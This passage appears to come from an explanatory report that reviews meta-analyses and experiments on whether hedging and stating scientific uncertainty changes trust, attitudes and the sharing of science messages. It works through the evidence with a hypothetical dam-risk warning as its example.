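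In their 2026 meta-analysis, Dries and colleagues pooled 28 experiments that measured trust in the source of a message, comparing messages that stated uncertainty with messages that did not. On average, stating uncertainty made no difference to trust. Individually, 23 of the experiments also found no effect.

The other five experiments did find an effect. If hedging never had any effect, and each experiment had a 5% chance of a false alarm, five or more false alarms would occur only about 1% of the time. Some of those effects are probably real, unless researchers were more likely to publish experiments that found something. Dries and colleagues looked for conditions that would explain the differences between experiments and found none.

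They also repeated the analysis with the seven cleanest experiments, in which the comparison text contained no uncertainty and the two texts differed only in the information about uncertainty. The result was the same.

### Gaps, disputes and error ranges

Dries and colleagues put every kind of uncertainty into one average. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, separated epistemic, consensus and technical uncertainty. They pooled 43 articles with 62,895 participants and looked at four outcomes. The table gives the effect of stating each kind of uncertainty as *d*, with 95% confidence intervals:

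| Outcome | Epistemic (gaps in knowledge) | Consensus (disagreement) | Technical (imprecision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | 0.29 (0.00 to 0.59) | 0.41 (0.26 to 0.56) | 0.13 (0.05 to 0.21) |
| Credibility | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.17) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.02) | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.02) |
| Attitudes | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.10) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.00) | −0.15 (−0.24 to −0.07) |
| Intention to act | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.05) | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.00) | 0.04 (−0.19 to 0.28) |

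Admitting a gap in knowledge raised credibility slightly (*d* = 0.09, with an interval whose lower bound is zero). Between two random readers, one of each version, the one who saw the admission gives the higher rating about 52.5% of the time. Disagreement and imprecision had a negative effect on attitudes, meaning what people think of the subject itself, such as a vaccine or gene editing. A reader can therefore trust the scientists as much as before and still like the technology less. The −0.15 effect for imprecision comes from only three studies.

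The credibility effects are both small, but the gap between 0.09 for epistemic uncertainty and −0.06 for technical uncertainty is larger than chance would easily produce. Guo and colleagues suggest that readers may attribute gaps in knowledge to the complexity of nature, which nobody controls, but blame scientists for imprecise tools or for failing to agree. The researchers call this idea preliminary, and no one has tested it. If it is right, the dam company shouldn't count on the gain found for epistemic uncertainty, because the town can fairly ask why nobody replaced the broken instruments at the eastern end.

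Disagreement can reduce credibility by more than the pooled −0.08 when readers see it directly. In an experiment in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, sources that gave conflicting information about a medicine received an average credibility rating of 38, compared with 49 for sources whose information was only ambiguous (*d* = 0.50). Calling the sources doctors raised both ratings but left the gap almost unchanged (*d* = 0.48). Both groups read uncertain information, so the 0.50 measures how much more credibility sources lose by conflicting than by being ambiguous. Guo's figures instead compare disagreement with no uncertainty, often in a news text that reports the dispute second-hand.

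Across all three kinds of uncertainty, hedging slightly lowered credibility in health messages (*d* = −0.08). The small gains in messages about technology (0.05) and the environment (0.06) were not significant. Hedging also lowered credibility in countries that score high on an index of discomfort with uncertainty (−0.15), but had no effect in the others (0.01). Most of the evidence from high-scoring countries comes from one multi-country study by Kerr and colleagues, so this contrast could reflect that study's materials as much as national culture.

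### What longer texts changed

The texts in the experiments ran from 23 to 1,227 words, with a median of 123. Guo and colleagues tested whether the effect of stating uncertainty depended on that length, for all three kinds of uncertainty together:

| Outcome | Change in *d* per extra word | Over 500 extra words |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | −0.0003 | −0.15 |
| Attitudes | +0.0004 | +0.20 |
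| Credibility | not significant | – |
| Intention to act | not significant | – |

Stating uncertainty in a longer text made the subject seem less uncertain than stating it in a short one, and was less likely to put people off. If the estimate is taken literally, about 300 more words would cancel the −0.12 effect of disagreement on attitudes. The long dam warning has 85 more words than the flat one, which would offset only about 0.03.

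Guo and colleagues think a longer text may reassure readers because it tells them more. Another possible explanation is the dilution effect, in which one sentence of doubt has less influence when 500 words of findings surround it, and some readers may miss it altogether. If so, the longer text protects attitudes by obscuring the hedge. The two explanations lead to opposite advice, and the data do not show which is correct.

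The comparison is also between studies, not between versions of the same text. A study that used a 1,000-word article probably differed from one that used a 50-word notice in subject, participants and type of hedge, and any of these differences could produce the pattern. Guo and colleagues describe the effect as negligible and warn that other factors may explain it. Anthropic's announcement is nearly twice as long as the longest text in their sample, so these figures can't be reliably applied to it.

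Length did not significantly change the effect of hedging on credibility in either direction (third row). Of these findings, this one matters most to worries about long explanations.

### Why the two results fit together

At first sight one team found nothing and the other found several effects. Much of the difference comes from what each of them counted.

Dries and colleagues counted only trust in the source. Guo and colleagues combined trust in the source with trust in the claim as "credibility", although van der Bles and colleagues had found that hedging lowers trust in the claim more than trust in the source. Guo and colleagues also measured attitudes and intentions, which Dries and colleagues left out, and the clearest negative effects are in attitudes. Guo and colleagues excluded socioeconomic subjects such as unemployment and tax.

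The remaining difference is mostly a matter of averaging. Guo's credibility figures come from 13 studies of epistemic uncertainty, 12 of consensus uncertainty and 23 of technical uncertainty. A rough average weighted by those numbers is

$$\frac{13 \times 0.09 - 12 \times 0.08 - 23 \times 0.06}{48} \approx -0.02$$

which is as close to zero as the result that Dries and colleagues report. Once someone mixes the three kinds, the small gain from admitting gaps disappears into the small losses from the others.

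Neither team found an effect on trust as large as Cohen's benchmark for a small effect, and most single experiments were too small to reliably detect anything below that benchmark. The median study in Guo's sample had 380 participants. If hedging truly changes trust by *d* = 0.1, an experiment that splits 380 people into two groups will get a statistically significant result only about one time in six. Small experiments would therefore produce many null results even if hedging had a slight effect, so the pooled average is better evidence than the count of 23.

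Guo's average leaves out 23 otherwise usable articles, about a third of those the team could have included, because they did not report enough statistics and the team got no data from their authors. A standard test found no sign that small studies with disappointing results were missing, but it can't show what the 23 articles would have added.

### Opposite reactions that cancel out

An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions, as the trial of balanced vaccine leaflets showed. Dries and colleagues looked for such reactions in two experiments published in 2025. They expected hedging to lower trust when the evidence fits a reader's beliefs and to raise trust when the evidence does not.

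For the first experiment, in September 2023, the researchers recruited 601 Americans, with both supporters and opponents of COVID-19 vaccines well represented. Participants rated how safe they thought the vaccines were, did a spot-the-difference puzzle to make their ratings less fresh in their minds, and then read a statement from an unnamed scientific institute. The institute reported either a link or no link between the vaccines and Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face. Half of each group also read that the finding was uncertain, partly because data were missing. The second experiment, with 1,001 Americans, followed the same steps, but participants rated their beliefs about extreme weather and read that hurricanes had or had not become more frequent since 1900.

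A reader who thinks vaccines are safe gets a high score for consistency after reading "no link" and a low one after reading "link". Let *z* be that score in standard deviations from the average. The researchers' model then gives the effect of the hedge on trust in the claim as

$$\text{vaccines: } -0.03 - 0.34z \qquad\qquad \text{hurricanes: } 0.02 - 0.40z$$

The table applies these formulas, and the matching ones for trust in the source, to three readers. The figures are in standard deviations of the trust ratings.

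| How well the evidence fits the reader's belief | Vaccines: claim | Vaccines: source | Hurricanes: claim | Hurricanes: source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly (*z* = −1) | +0.31 | +0.34 | +0.42 | +0.53 |
| Averagely (*z* = 0) | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Well (*z* = 1) | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.29 |

The middle row is also the average for the whole sample, because *z* averages zero. A researcher who ignored people's beliefs would have reported that hedging had little or no effect on trust, even though the effects in the top and bottom rows are larger than most in the literature. The average also depends on the audience. If the audience's beliefs fitted the hurricane statement half a standard deviation better than this sample's did, the hedge would lower trust in the claim by 0.18. If they fitted it half a standard deviation worse, the hedge would raise trust by 0.22.

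In the hurricane experiment, stating the uncertainty brought the trust of people with opposing beliefs closer together. People mostly trusted what they agreed with when there was no hedge, but their beliefs made almost no difference to their trust when there was one. Dries and colleagues think that a hedge makes unwelcome evidence seem less opposed to the reader's views and welcome evidence less supportive of them. Participants' ratings of how well the statement matched their own views fit this explanation.

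In the vaccine experiment, the pattern held for the statement that there was no link but not for the statement that there was one, possibly because too few people with strong views read the second. Vaccine supporters who read a hedged "no link" trusted the claim less, but their trust in the institute did not fall. Van der Bles and colleagues had found that prior attitudes did not change how people reacted to hedges. Dries and colleagues suspect that the texts in that study, on subjects such as unemployment and migration figures, were not controversial enough for beliefs to matter much.

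Hedging can also change what people believe even when it makes them trust the statement less. Vaccine supporters trusted the hedged "no link" statement less than the unhedged one, yet the hedged version left them more inclined to think there was a link.

Audiences differ in their taste for uncertainty as well as in their beliefs. Dries and colleagues cite experiments in which people who like to hear about scientific uncertainty found hedged news more credible, and people who do not found it less so. Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or not sure enough?*, had Americans read journalism that presented brain imaging as either full of uncertainty or fairly certain, and concluded that trust may depend on whether scientists' uncertainty matches what knowledgeable readers will tolerate. The dam company is addressing both kinds of resident, and those who already think the dam is dangerous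 are most likely to believe a low estimate if the company also states how uncertain it is.

### Hedged findings spread less

In an experiment on trust, everyone reads the text the researchers hand them. Outside one, people mostly read what others pass on, and a hedge can affect how many people see a message at all. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, looked at 2.16 million English-language tweets from 2017 to 2023 that contained phrases such as "study shows" or "new paper". A language model, which the researchers checked against human ratings, scored how uncertain each one sounded. They then related that score to the number of retweets:

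| One standard deviation more of | Change in retweets |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty, compared with the same person's other tweets | −3.9% |
| Uncertainty in a person's tweets on average | −10.4% |
| Words in the tweet | +12.1% |
| Moral and emotional words | +1.6% |
| Followers (about 723,000 more) | +66% |

Each extra word in a tweet was associated with about 2% more retweets, while each additional point of uncertainty on the seven-point scale was associated with 10% fewer. At face value, five extra words would offset one point of uncertainty. But longer tweets probably also contained more information, so there is no reason to expect padding to increase retweets.

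People may tweet more cautiously about duller findings, so we can't tell from the tweets alone whether hedging caused the loss. Stavrova and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 292 people, using ChatGPT to write a more certain and a less certain version of each of ten real tweets. Participants were less willing to share the less certain versions (*d* = 0.22) and trusted them less (*d* = 0.39).

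Both effects are as large as they are partly because the wording was exaggerated. One original tweet reported that a probiotic "may increase" how much protein people absorb. The certain version said that a study "unequivocally demonstrates" this, and the uncertain version said that the probiotic "might potentially" do so. The experiment compared an overstated claim with a doubly hedged one and did not test the ordinary hedge. It also measured only what participants said they would share.

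A loss of 4% is small for one message, but over many messages it means the public hears confident messages more often, whatever the evidence behind them. A survey of trust will not detect this. The dam company can avoid the problem by writing to every household, but a neighbour who summarizes the letter online will probably leave out the range.

### Weaknesses the experiments share

Of the 28 experiments in the 2026 meta-analysis, 27 used fictitious material and 15 did not name a specific author, according to a magazine summary of the paper, Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026). Readers can judge an invented institute only by its message. In the vaccine experiment by Dries and colleagues, ratings of the claim and of the source correlated at 0.85, so participants hardly told the two apart. The researchers deliberately left the institute unnamed because Americans'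 trust in real ones follows party lines. The result may therefore not apply to the CDC, about which most readers have already made up their minds.

According to Reporterzy.info, 18 of the 28 comparison texts already contained words such as "about" or "maybe". Those experiments compared less hedging with more hedging, which pulls the measured difference towards zero. This may matter little, since readers in the British experiments did not notice words like "estimated", and the seven experiments with unhedged comparison texts gave similar results to the rest. But if those seven were of typical size, their combined margin of error is at least ±0.08, so they cannot rule out a small effect in either direction.

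Researchers do not agree on how to measure uncertainty. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found 68 different measures. The 0.41 in Guo's table for the effect of disagreement on perceived uncertainty is therefore an average of answers to questions that may not have meant the same thing.

Almost all the experiments measured trust once, immediately after people read the text. The averages therefore leave out how hedging reduced the loss of trust when new evidence contradicted the official in Batteux's study and the health authority in Dries's 2024 study. Gretton and Mastroianni call for measuring long-term responses as well.

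Finally, hardly anyone has varied length and hedging separately. In nine of the 28 experiments, the researchers also changed how complex the text was or added unrelated information. In Batteux's experiment and the vaccine leaflet trial, the hedged text was also the longer one. To separate the two, a team would need four versions, here of the dam warning:

| | No hedge | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The 2% figure alone | The figure and its range |
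| Long | The figure and how the engineers measured it | The same account, with the range and the missing readings |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of hedging, and comparing the rows would show the effect of length. The organizations worry about the bottom right-hand cell, where a long text might make a hedge look evasive or give it the context that makes it sound honest. To have an 80% chance of detecting that length changes the effect of a hedge by *d* = 0.1, researchers would need about 3,100 readers per version, or roughly 12,500 in all, which is more than Kerr and colleagues recruited across twelve countries.
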